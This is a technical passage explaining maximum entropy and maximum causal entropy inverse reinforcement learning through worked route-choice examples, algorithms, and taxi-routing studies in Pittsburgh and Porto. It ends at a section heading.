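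| After step 1 | (0, −0.800) | (0.5, 0.310) | (0, −0.010) | −1.3042 |
| After step 2 | (0, −0.840) | (0.5, 0.302) | (0, −0.002) | −1.3040 |

In the first step, all weights are zero and the four routes are equally likely, so the model's motorway share is 50%, compared with the commuter's 30%. The gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and multiplying it by the step size of 4 gives a new weight of −0.8. The learner then recomputes the four probabilities, which give a motorway share of 31%, and repeats the process.

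The correction is the same one the courier's learner made at the start, but the inner loop now returns a probability for every route instead of a single best route. The model's counts therefore move smoothly as the weights change, and the search can settle at (0.5, 0.3) instead of jumping from corner to corner. As the match improves, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the weights settle, whereas in the projection method w itself shrinks towards zero.

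The commuter's learner listed every route to compute the gradient, which is impossible in a road network. Ziebart and colleagues compute the same expectations with two sweeps over the states. Maximum entropy models were already known in language processing, where Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra fitted them by maximum likelihood in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*. Lau, Rosenfeld and Roukos noted that these models have a guaranteed unique solution and an algorithm that converges to it, but listed the amount of computation among the disadvantages.

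### What is now unique

The maximum-entropy rule selects exactly one distribution over paths. If two different distributions matched the expert's totals and tied for the highest entropy, their average would also match the totals and would have higher entropy than either, so a tie is impossible. The starting weights and the step size affect how long the search takes but not the distribution it approaches.

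Maximum entropy IRL finds a probability distribution over paths. Gammelli and colleagues describe it as finding a distribution over reward functions, but their formulas, like everyone else's, assign probabilities to paths. Bayesian IRL, a different family of methods, returns a distribution over rewards.

The weights in the commuter example are also unique, but this depends on the features. If the learner adds a feature for avoiding the bridge, raising its weight and the bridge's weight by the same amount adds a constant to every route's reward and changes no probability. Snoswell and colleagues write that the method resolves the reward ambiguity. This is true only if the features don't overlap in this way, and even then the weights are unique only under the model's assumptions about how the expert chooses. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in their 2007 workshop abstract that the learner can earn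 nearly the expert's reward even when it cannot determine that reward from the data.

Doubling a reward never changes which policy is optimal, but under maximum entropy it does change the choice probabilities. Doubling the commuter's weights to (0, −1.69) cuts the motorway share from 30% to 16%. Larger weights describe an expert who chooses more consistently. The model cannot distinguish a commuter with strong tastes and erratic habits from one with mild tastes and steady habits, because the probabilities depend only on the ratio of taste to noise.

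The zero reward also no longer fits every possible behaviour. Under maximum entropy, it predicts that every route is equally likely, which the 30% motorway share contradicts.

### Experts who make mistakes

With finite weights, every possible path has a positive probability. Gleave and Toyer highlight this as important for modelling people, who often fail to make the best choice in complex tasks. The model treats a worse choice as a random mistake that is less likely the more reward it loses. A path with one unit less reward than the best is 37% as likely as the best, and one with five units less is 0.7% as likely.

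Worse paths that are each unlikely can still have a high combined probability. If there is one best path and 1,000 others that each earn five units less reward, the best path has a probability of only 13%. If the expert takes the best path 90% of the time, the learner will therefore infer larger weights than those that produce a five-unit gap.

Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds because the model matches the same feature expectations, so it also matches what the expert does badly. If the planner should do better than the expert, the learner can keep the weights and solve the ordinary forward problem, which always selects a path with the highest reward. For the commuter, that path is A or C, never the motorway. This is sensible if the motorway trips were mistakes. But if the commuter takes the motorway when the side streets are busy, and no feature records traffic, the planner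 treats good decisions as noise.

An expert who always takes the same route is a limiting case. If the commuter always takes A, no finite weights match (1, 0) exactly. As the bridge's weight grows and the motorway's falls, the probability of A approaches 1 and the likelihood keeps rising.

Abbeel and Ng's mixture policies can also reproduce varied behaviour, but the mixture as a whole is not derived from a single reward. Ziebart and colleagues replace the mixture with one stochastic policy derived from one set of reward weights.

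One of the commuter's projection mixtures gave route B a probability of exactly zero, and the other gave route D zero, so a single trip on the excluded route would refute that mixture. The maximum-entropy model gives routes B and D a probability of 15% each. With the bridge and the motorway both closed, it predicts that 35% of trips can go ahead unchanged, whereas the two mixtures predicted 51% and 19%.

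### What counts as an alternative

Computing an entropy requires first deciding what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose a new street splits route C into two versions that differ by one block. The commuter still uses the bridge on half of all trips and the motorway on 30%, but the learner now counts five routes.

| Routes counted | Bridge weight | Motorway weight | A | B | C (all versions) | D |
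|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0 | −0.847 | 35.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Five | 0.488 | −0.525 | 31.4% | 11.4% | 38.6% | 18.6% |

Under the learned reward, the commuter now likes the bridge. Only two of the five routes cross it, so an indifferent commuter would cross it on 40% of trips, and matching the observed 50% takes a positive weight on the bridge.

*Entropy and Uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, 1986) established that the principle is sensitive in this way in general. Its answer can change with the choice of possibilities even though it still satisfies every empirical constraint. A defender can reply that the existence of another street is itself information, so the two answers reflect different knowledge. That is a fair defence of the principle's consistency, but it is less help to someone building a route model, who has to decide whether a one-block detour is a new route and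 gets no guidance from the principle.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested how people behave in such a case. They asked 80 people recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group had one path on the left and an equally long one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group had two additional paths on the right, similar to the first one there and just as long. The exponential model, with rewards set from the first group's choices, predicted that 23% of this group would choose the left, but 41% did.

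Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar paths there are. Their model predicted 47.5% for the second group, and with only 37 people in it, the difference from 41% was not statistically significant. If paths with identical features count as a single option, the two versions of C merge and the commuter's weights return to (0, −0.847). Deciding how similar two paths have to be is harder, and their model does this with a bandwidth estimated from sampled paths.

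The learner could also assign probabilities to single actions instead of whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two approaches using an example with three equally good routes. At the first junction, the driver either commits to route 3 or takes a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. Their path model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities to the turns at each junction, based on the best reward still available after each turn, gives route 3 a probability of one half and the other two routes one quarter each.

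They object that this makes the forecast depend on where the roads fork, so the return journey can have different shares, and that the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable. These are serious faults if the three routes are distinct. But if routes 1 and 2 are nearly the same, the choices of Bobu and colleagues' participants suggest that a half and two quarters is probably the better forecast.

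On 7,403 Pittsburgh taxi trips held out from training, the path model's most likely route covered an average of 78.8% of the actual route by distance, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model. Ziebart and colleagues sped up the computation by counting only a fixed class of reasonably good paths as alternatives, which also limited the number of routes with loops.

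## Computing the maximum-entropy gradient

Listing every route works for the commuter but not for a road network. In the Pittsburgh network that Ziebart and colleagues studied, a driver has about three possible turns at the end of each road segment, so each added segment roughly triples the number of routes. There are about 59,000 routes of ten segments and more than 10²³ routes of fifty.

Fortunately, the gradient doesn't depend on the individual paths. A path's feature total is the sum of the features of its states, so the model's expected total depends only on the visit counts, the expected number of times n(s) that the model visits each state s:

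Σ P(y) f(y) = Σ n(s) φ(s),

where the first sum runs over paths and the second over states. Two passes over the states are enough to compute n(s).

### The backward and forward passes

A path's weight, exp(w·f(y)), is a product with one factor per step. All paths that begin with the same step share its factor, so the learner can multiply by it once instead of once per path. Let Z(s) be the total weight of all paths from state s to the goal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, write this total as a recursion:

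Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s′).

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that a leads to. If only states have features, r(s, a) is w·φ(s). For a trip with deterministic transitions and a known start and goal, the whole computation is as follows.

```
BACKWARD PASS
Z(goal) ← 1, and Z(s) ← 0 for every other state s
repeat T times:
    for every state s except the goal:
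        for every action a in s, leading to s′:
            Z(s, a) ← exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′)
        Z(s) ← sum of Z(s, a) over the actions a

LOCAL ACTION PROBABILITIES
for every state s except the goal, if Z(s) > 0:
    P(a | s) ← Z(s, a) / Z(s)

FORWARD PASS
n₁(start) ← 1, and n₁(s) ← 0 for every other state s
for t = 1 to T:
    for every state s′:
        nₜ₊₁(s′) ← sum of nₜ(s) × P(a | s)
                   over all s except the goal and all a leading to s′

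GRADIENT
n(s) ← n₁(s) + n₂(s) + … + nₜ₊₁(s), with t = T
gradient ← μ_E − sum of n(s) × φ(s) over all states s
```

The learner adds a multiple of the gradient to the weights and runs both passes again. T has to be large enough for the sums to converge. In a network without loops, setting T to the number of steps in the longest path is enough. Each sweep handles every turn once, which takes about 900,000 multiplications on the Pittsburgh network.

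Ziebart and colleagues published two versions of the backward pass in 2008. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* starts with Z = 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, as above. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts with Z = 1 in every state, so a driver who is still on the road after T steps counts as having finished, wherever the car is.

### Three routes and label bias

The three-route network from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Routes 1 and 2 share a road as far as a fork, and route 3 goes straight to the goal. All three routes have the same reward. If we set it to zero, every exponential equals 1, so the sums count routes.

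| State | Z | Local action probabilities | Visit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | – | 1 |
| Fork | 1 + 1 = 2 | Route 1: 1/2, route 2: 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Start | 1 + 2 = 3 | Route 3: 1/3, shared road: 2/3 | 1 |

The backward pass fills in the second column from top to bottom. The forward pass then places one driver at the start, who reaches the fork with probability two thirds. Routes 1 and 2 each get half of that probability, so all three routes have a probability of one third.

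Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with an action-by-action model in which P(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the reward of the best route that begins with a. At the start, Q* is zero in both directions, so this action-by-action model gives route 3 a probability of 1/2 and the other two routes 1/4 each.

Both models generate actions one at a time, but they value the fork differently. The path model's value is ln Z = ln 2 = 0.69 because it counts both ways to continue from there. The action-by-action model uses only the better of the two, so its value is 0.

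Researchers who work on conditional random fields, a family of models for labelling sequences, call this problem label bias. The action-by-action model divides probability among the alternatives at each fork along a route, without comparing the route with those that branched off earlier. Routes through parts of the network with many forks therefore get too little probability.

The bias can even reverse the ranking of the routes. Suppose route 3 is worse than the other two by 0.3.

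| Model | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paths | 36.5% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| Action by action | 28.7% | 28.7% | 42.6% |

The action-by-action model gives the worst route the highest probability. On the way back, with equal rewards again, the driver chooses among three roads in a single decision, so this model gives route 3 a probability of one third instead of one half.

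The action-by-action model is also harder to fit. Its likelihood, unlike the path model's, can have several peaks, so a gradient search may stop at one that isn't the highest.

### Other uses of the sums

The sums can also give the expected number of times that the driver takes each turn. For this, Ziebart and colleagues run a second summing pass forwards from the start, which gives Z′(s), the total weight of all paths from the start to s. The expected count for the turn a, from s to s′, is then

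Z′(s) · exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s′) / Z(start).

For the turn onto the shared road, this is 1 × 1 × 2 / 3 = 2/3, the same as before. The product combines every way of reaching the turn with every way of continuing after it.

A learner that has watched part of a trip can use the same sums to guess the destination. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination is proportional to its prior probability times

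Z(current position) / Z(start),

with both sums computed for that destination. Suppose a driver has just reached the fork. For the goal above, the ratio is 2/3. Another destination has two equally good routes from the start, only one of which passes the fork, so its ratio is 1/2. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, the goal now has a probability of 57%. Ziebart and colleagues used this method to predict which of five Pittsburgh locations a taxi was heading for.

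### Loops and numbers too small to store

A network with loops has infinitely many paths, because a driver can go round a loop any number of times. Suppose a circular road leaves a junction and returns to it, at a cost of 0.5 per lap. Each lap multiplies a path's weight by exp(−0.5) = 0.607, so the weights for all possible numbers of laps sum to 1 + 0.607 + 0.368 + … = 2.54. With two such roads at the same junction, the driver has two choices for each lap, so the combined weight of all paths with a given number of laps is 1.21 times that of paths with one lap fewer, and the sum grows without limit.

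Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum over paths can be infinite even when every reward is negative. They also state that the maximum-entropy weights must give a finite sum if every demonstration reaches its goal in a finite number of steps. But the search for those weights may pass through others that give an infinite sum. For example, if every road segment in Pittsburgh had the same reward and led to three choices, that reward would have to be below roughly −ln 3 = −1.10 for the sum to be finite. A search that starts from zero weights fails this condition immediately. Limiting the number of steps keeps the sum finite, although the longest paths may then dominate it.

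A finite sum can still be too small or too large for a computer to store. In double precision, exp(−1000) rounds to zero. If the only two routes from a state have rewards of −1000 and −1001, the program computes Z = 0 and then divides zero by zero to get the action probabilities.

The remedy is to store ln Z instead of Z and to add exponentials with the log-sum-exp formula,

ln Σ exp(xᵢ) = m + ln Σ exp(xᵢ − m), where m is the largest xᵢ.

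Subtracting m makes the largest exponential exactly 1, so the sum can neither underflow to zero nor overflow. For the two routes, m = −1000 and ln Z = −1000 + ln(1 + 0.368) = −999.687. The first route's probability is exp(−1000 + 999.687) = 0.731, and the second's is 0.269.

In this form, the backward pass becomes

ln Z(s) ← ln Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + ln Z(s′) ),

which is value iteration with the maximum over actions replaced by a log-sum-exp, also known as soft value iteration. A state that can't yet reach the goal has ln Z = −∞, and the program has to leave it out of the calculation. The formula prevents rounding problems only. It doesn't help when the true sum is infinite.

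### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the GPS traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and split the traces into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403.

The 22 features describe how many miles of a route fall into each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how many times the driver goes straight on or turns left, right, hard left or hard right. Each trip ends at its own destination, where the driver incurs no more cost, but all trips share one set of weights, so the learner can fit them to trips with different destinations.

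Given the start and the destination, each model had to predict the route.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability of a test trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
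| Action by action, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model's lead was statistically significant on all three measures. But most of its improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs, which the action-by-action model also did. The action-by-action model improved matched distance by 5.4 percentage points over the fastest route, and the path model added another 1.1.

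The difference in log-probability looks larger. It means the path model made a typical test trip about 2.9 times as likely as the action-by-action model did. Part of this may come from counting only reasonably good paths as alternatives, because giving absurd routes no probability leaves more for sensible ones.

Better features helped more than the change of model. When Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, the share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips with at least 90% of their distance matched rose to 61.0%. Models that predict each turn directly from the driver's destination matched only about 62% of the distance. They have to learn separate turn probabilities for different destinations, with little data for each.

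### Where the published passes are only approximate

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed twelve years later that the published passes don't always compute the visit counts the model implies. Snoswell and colleagues proved this with a world in which the agent starts in a random state and can't influence where it goes, because every action leads to each state with equal probability.

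For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues had approximated the probability of a path as proportional to exp(w·f(y)) times the probabilities of its transitions. Suppose there are two states, with rewards of 0 and 1.10, whose exponentials are 1 and 3, and two actions that each lead to either state with equal probability. For paths of a fixed length, the formula puts the agent in the better state 75% of the time. The published passes give 50% for each state, whatever the rewards are, because both actions have the same Z and the forward pass moves the agent with the real transition probabilities.

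The two calculations differ because the formula gives extra weight to paths on which the agent was lucky, and the published forward pass ignores that weight. A real agent in this world would spend half its time in each state, which is what the published passes compute, so the counterexample raises doubts about the formula as well as the algorithm. Ziebart and colleagues had already called their treatment of random transitions approximate and proposed a different recursion.

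Even when transitions are deterministic, paths of different lengths can cause errors. Snoswell and colleagues illustrate their algorithm on a corridor of four states, s₁ to s₄, with a single action that moves the agent one state forward. Each path starts in s₁ and may end in any of the four states, so there are four possible paths. If all rewards are zero, each path has a probability of one quarter.

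| State | Paths that visit it | Exact visit count | Count from a forward pass with no way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| s₂ | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| s₃ | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s₄ | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last column is always 1 because the only action has probability 1. No reward weights can change these counts, so the learner can never match demonstrations that stop early.

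### An exact algorithm and a padding step

The exact algorithm tracks when a path reaches each state and allows it to end there. Let αₜ(s) be the total weight of all partial paths whose t-th state is s, and let L be the length of the longest demonstration, counted in states. Since a path may end at any length up to L, the partition function adds up all of these weights:

Z = Σₜ Σₛ αₜ(s), for t = 1 to L.

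The probability of being in state s at step t is then

αₜ(s) · (1 + total weight of all continuations from s) / Z,

where the 1 accounts for the paths that end at s. In the corridor, one partial path reaches s₂, and it has two continuations, to s₃ or on to s₄. The visit count is 1 × (1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75, as in the table. Adding these probabilities over t gives n(s), and the gradient follows as before. With random transitions, each weight also includes the transition probabilities, so the counts are exact for the formula of Ziebart and colleagues, including its optimism about luck.

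The basic version finds the continuations by running a separate backward pass for each path length from 1 to L. The number of backward sweeps therefore grows with L². For L = 400, a single gradient takes about 80,000 sweeps.

Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by padding every path to the same length. They add a "finished" state and an action that leads to it from anywhere, with no effect on the reward. A path that reaches the finished state stays there. In the corridor, the demonstration s₁, s₂ becomes s₁, s₂, finished, finished. Any move that was impossible in the original problem gets a reward of −∞, which gives it zero weight.

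Since all paths now have L states, one backward pass of about L sweeps is enough, which cuts the total from 80,000 sweeps to about 400. Stopping is now an ordinary action that the learner can weigh against the others. In the corridor, Z is 1 for the finished state and for s₄, where the agent can only finish. Working backwards gives Z = 2 for s₃, 3 for s₂ and 4 for s₁. The agent moves on from s₁ with probability 3/4, from s₂ with probability 2/3 and from s₃ with probability 1/2. Multiplying these gives visit counts of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for s₁ to s₄.

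In tests on random grids, padding made learning from ten paths about 10 times as fast on a 4 × 4 grid and about 100 times as fast on an 8 × 8 one.

### Testing the recovered reward

Comparing a recovered reward with the true one number by number is misleading, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues use the inverse learning error instead, a measure that Choi and Kim proposed in 2011. It requires knowing the true reward:

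1. Find an optimal policy for the true reward and another for the recovered reward.
2. Compute the value of both policies in every state under the true reward.
3. Add up the absolute differences over all states.

For the courier whose jobs pay 4 and 5, a recovered reward of (5, 4) leads to the near job. This lowers the depot's value from 4.05 to 3.6 and leaves the other states' values unchanged, so the error is 0.45. A recovered reward of (0, 5) has zero error because it sends the courier to the right job, but after the two-step diversion its error would be 0.32. A low error on the training map therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer.

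The main comparison used FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent tries to cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Each algorithm learned from 50 paths of an optimal policy, and Snoswell and colleagues repeated the test 50 times. They also included a 2010 revision of the original algorithm, which handles terminal states differently. This revision is not the maximum causal entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in the same year. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

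| Algorithm | Inverse learning error | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.8 |
| 2008 version | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| 2010 revision | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

The exact algorithm had less than a tenth of the error of either older version. Inverse learning error is a more independent measure than likelihood, which the exact algorithm is designed to maximise. The 2008 version had the same error in all 50 repeats, to the precision given, which suggests that its reward led to equally poor policies whatever the demonstrations were.

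The exact algorithm's remaining error came from unsuccessful demonstrations. An optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of FrozenLake episodes, and when Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful demonstrations, the error fell to 0.0. This is probably because the path formula treats an unlucky slip partly as a choice, so each fall into a hole raises the inferred reward for holes. Filtering works in a test, but it requires knowing what counts as success, which is part of what the learner is supposed to learn from the demonstrations.

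They also tested the exact algorithm on a simulated 500-state taxi problem and a ten-state chain. In all three problems, the error fell as the number of demonstrations grew.

### The Porto taxi study

For a larger test, Snoswell and colleagues used GPS traces from 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal. The road network has 292,604 segments and 594,933 turns. After removing trips that were incomplete, shorter than two minutes, cyclic or too far from the city, they had 19,359 paths and used 70% of them for training. Their 14 features measure how many metres of a route fall into each category of lanes, road type, speed limit and toll.

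Training a model took about 8 hours on a 24-core machine. Evaluating it on the training and test trips took about 60 hours, or 11 seconds per trip.

The table gives medians. Feature distance is the straight-line distance between the feature totals of the predicted and real routes, so lower is better.

| Model | Share of distance matched | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 64.3% | 0.840 km |
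| Shortest path | 50.5% | 0.995 km |
| 2008 algorithm | 31.4% | 178 km |
| Random weights | 27.1% | 220 km |

The exact algorithm matched about twice as much of the distance as the 2008 algorithm, and its feature distance was about 200 times smaller. Snoswell and colleagues describe these gaps as roughly one and three orders of magnitude, which is more than their figures support. The exact algorithm's advantage over taking the shortest path was much smaller, at 14 percentage points of distance matched.

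Fitting one reward to all drivers may limit how well any of these models can perform. *LiMIIRL* (2021) fitted several rewards to the same network, using paths of up to 300 segments. It found that 85–90% of the taxi drivers appeared to share a preference for higher speed limits, while others preferred the eastern suburbs or non-highway roads.

### Why the 2008 algorithm failed in Porto

The 2008 algorithm's feature distance of 178 km implies that its predicted routes were at least 60 km long for at least half of the trips, although no recorded trip was longer than 29 km. This follows because each segment's length counts once in each of the four groups of features, so a route of d kilometres has a feature vector with a length of at most 2d. The predicted routes apparently included long detours or loops.

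In Pittsburgh, the method had beaten every alternative. The counterexample with random transitions can't explain the difference, since both road networks are deterministic. Porto's shorter list of features can't explain it either, because the exact algorithm used the same list. That list left out turns, which may help explain why even the best model matched less of the distance in Porto than in Pittsburgh.

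The most likely explanation is that the models considered different sets of paths. In Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues counted only reasonably good routes to each trip's destination. The algorithm they published has no such restriction, and because it starts with Z = 1 in every state, it also counts paths that never reach the destination. Snoswell and colleagues analyse that published algorithm and appear to have used it for Porto. The Pittsburgh results may have come from a different version, because *Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses the same taxi data with the version that starts from the goal.

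The optimiser may also have mattered. In Pittsburgh, the learner used exponentiated gradient steps, which multiply each cost by a positive number:

costᵢ ← costᵢ · exp(step size × gradientᵢ).

A cost that starts out positive stays positive under this update, so driving in circles can never raise the total reward. For Porto, Snoswell and colleagues report using L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that allows weights of either sign unless the user sets bounds. If some type of road has a positive reward, the best route may go back and forth along such a road for as long as the model permits.

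L-BFGS-B also checks whether each step improves the objective. If the visit counts are wrong, the computed gradient may not point uphill, and the search can stop early. This would fit the 2008 algorithm's scores, which were only slightly better than those of random weights.

Snoswell and colleagues attribute the poor result to the approximate gradients. They are probably right about the algorithm as published, but the Porto test doesn't show how that algorithm would have performed with the restricted set of paths and the optimiser used in Pittsburgh.

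## Handling random transitions with causal entropy

For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues used this path formula in 2008:

P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) · ∏ P(s′ | s, a) / Z,

where the product runs over the steps of y. Gammelli and colleagues still give a path distribution of this kind in their 2026 textbook. As the two-state counterexample showed, the formula gives extra weight to lucky paths.

### A risky shortcut

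Gleave and Toyer show the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can reach a goal by a safe path, which always earns 1, or take a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and otherwise into a pit with a reward of −100. Without discounting or other rewards, the path formula gives the following result.

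| Path | Transition probability | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 2.718 | 2.718 | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | 1/2 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, falls into the pit | 1/2 | about 10⁻⁴³ | about 0 | about 0 |

No agent can behave like this. An agent that takes the shortcut a third of the time falls into the pit on a sixth of its trips and earns −15.8 on average, while the paths in the table earn 1.

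Gleave and Toyer describe the error as a "log cost". Moving the transition probability into the exponent gives the lucky shortcut a score of 1 + ln ½ = 0.31, as if the agent could guarantee the lucky outcome by giving up 0.69 units of reward. If the shortcut earned 11 when it worked, the formula would give the lucky path a probability of 99.99%, although no policy can follow it more than half the time.

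More demonstrations don't help. Suppose the features mark only the goal and the pit, and the expert always takes the safe path. The lucky shortcut has the same features as the safe path, so the formula always gives it half the safe path's weight. The safe path therefore never gets more than two thirds of the probability, however low the learner sets the reward for the pit.

To derive the formula, Ziebart and colleagues first imagined that the outcome of every action is randomly drawn in advance. This makes the MDP deterministic, so the ordinary path distribution applies, and the learner averages it over all possible sets of outcomes. In the example, the agent splits evenly between the two routes if the shortcut will work and takes the safe path if it won't, which averages to 75% safe and 25% lucky shortcut.

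This average is generally intractable, so they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every random outcome. Here Z is 5.44 if the shortcut works and 2.72 if it doesn't, and ignoring that difference changes 75% and 25% to two thirds and one third. Even the exact average is unrealistic, because it describes an agent that knows beforehand whether the shortcut will work.

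### Two sources of entropy

When transitions are random, a path is unpredictable partly because of the agent's choices and partly because of chance. Gleave and Toyer split its entropy accordingly:

entropy of the path = transition entropy + causal entropy.

Transition entropy is the expected total uncertainty about each next state, given the current state and action. Causal entropy is the expected total uncertainty about each action, given what the agent knows when it acts:

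H_causal(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ ln πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The subscript on π allows the policy to change over time, as it may need to when the number of steps is limited. The next table gives both parts, in nats, for agents that take the shortcut with different probabilities.

| Chance of taking the shortcut | Causal entropy | Transition entropy | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 |
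| 2/3 | 0.637 | 0.462 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

An agent that maximised path entropy would choose the shortcut two thirds of the time just because its outcome is uncertain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls this extra attraction "bonus entropy". Causal entropy has no such bonus, and it is highest when the agent chooses evenly. (The 2008 formula also gives an even split when all rewards are zero, because it weights paths by their transition probabilities. Its fault appears only when rewards differ.)

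Causal entropy also differs from the conditional entropy of actions given the whole sequence of states, which includes states the agent had not yet seen when it chose each action. In the example, anyone who sees the whole sequence can tell which route the agent took, so the conditional entropy is zero for every policy.

### The maximum causal entropy problem

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept the requirement to match the expert's features but changed what the learner maximises:

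maximise H_causal(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E and Σₐ πₜ(a | s) = 1 for every state and time.

The transition probabilities are fixed inputs, so the learner can vary only the agent's choices. As before, a multiplier for each feature turns the matching requirement into a price:

Λ(π, w) = H_causal(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

For any fixed w, let g(w) be the largest value of Λ over all policies. The dual problem is to minimize g(w) over w. Since w·μ(π) is the policy's value under the reward w·φ(s, a), computing g(w) means solving a forward problem in which the agent receives that reward plus a bonus of −ln πₜ(a | s) for each action. The bonus is larger for less likely actions.

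The solution starts from a single state. Suppose the value Q(a) of each action is known, and the agent picks action a with probability p(a). It then earns

Σ p(a) · (Q(a) − ln p(a)).

With a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives Q(a) − ln p(a) − 1 + λ = 0. So p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), and substituting this back gives a best total of ln Σ exp(Q(a)). Applying the same step from the last decision back to the first gives soft value iteration:

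Qₜ(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′),

Vₜ(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)),

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)).

For the path formula, the backward pass computes r(s, a) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)) instead. It exponentiates before averaging, so one excellent outcome can outweigh a disastrous one. In the example, the shortcut gets a value of 0.31, compared with 1 for the safe path. Soft value iteration averages the values themselves, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100) = −49.5. The causal model therefore takes the shortcut with probability about 10⁻²².

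### The full algorithm

Once the learner has the policy for the current w, the gradient of g is μ(π) − μ_E. Moving downhill on g therefore means adding a multiple of μ_E − μ(π) to the weights, the same correction as in the 2008 method. For paths of T decisions, the procedure is:

```
w ← 0
repeat until μ is close enough to μ_E:

    BACKWARD PASS (soft value iteration)
    V_T(s) ← 0 for every state s
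    for t = T−1 down to 0:
        for every state s:
            for every action a:
                Q_t(s, a) ← w·φ(s, a) + γ × sum of P(s′ | s, a) × V_t+1(s′)
            V_t(s) ← ln of the sum of exp(Q_t(s, a)) over a
            π_t(a | s) ← exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)) for every a

    FORWARD PASS
    d_0(s) ← probability of starting in s
    for t = 0 to T−2:
        d_t+1(s′) ← sum of d_t(s) × π_t(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) over s and a
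    μ ← sum of γᵗ × d_t(s) × π_t(a | s) × φ(s, a) over t, s and a

    UPDATE
    w ← w + step size × (μ_E − μ)
```

If paths have no fixed length and γ is below 1, the learner repeats the backward update until the values settle. Gleave and Toyer cite a proof that the values converge to a unique solution, so the same policy applies at every time step.

For example, suppose an expert takes the shortcut on 20% of trips and falls on 10% of all trips. The only feature marks a fall, so μ_E = 0.1. The step size is 16.

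| | Weight on a fall | Value of the shortcut | Chance of taking it | Model's falls | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% | −0.150 |
| After step 1 | −2.40 | −1.20 | 23.1% | 11.6% | −0.016 |
| After step 2 | −2.65 | −1.33 | 21.0% | 10.5% | −0.005 |
| Limit | −2.77 | −1.39 | 20% | 10% | 0 |

The path formula can match the same 10% fall rate, but with a weight of only −1.10. It puts 60% of trips on the safe path, 30% on the lucky shortcut and 10% in the pit, so the shortcut appears to work three times out of four. A planner using this weight would take too much risk. For example, it would choose a different road with a 10% risk of falling and a benefit of 0.2, because 0.2 − 0.11 is positive. With the causal weight, the road scores 0.2 − 0.28, which is negative, so the planner would reject it.

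The dual approach works because the problem is convex when the unknowns are the probabilities of whole action sequences, with each action depending only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer call the problem non-convex because their unknowns are the action probabilities at each step, which multiply together along a path. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) also require that some policy can achieve the expert's feature expectations and that the solution gives every action a positive probability.

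The forecasting game of Grünwald and Dawid also extends to this setting. For a forecaster who sees each state only as it occurs, the causal model gives the lowest worst-case log loss over all policies that match the features, a guarantee the path formula lacks.

### The same answer from maximum likelihood

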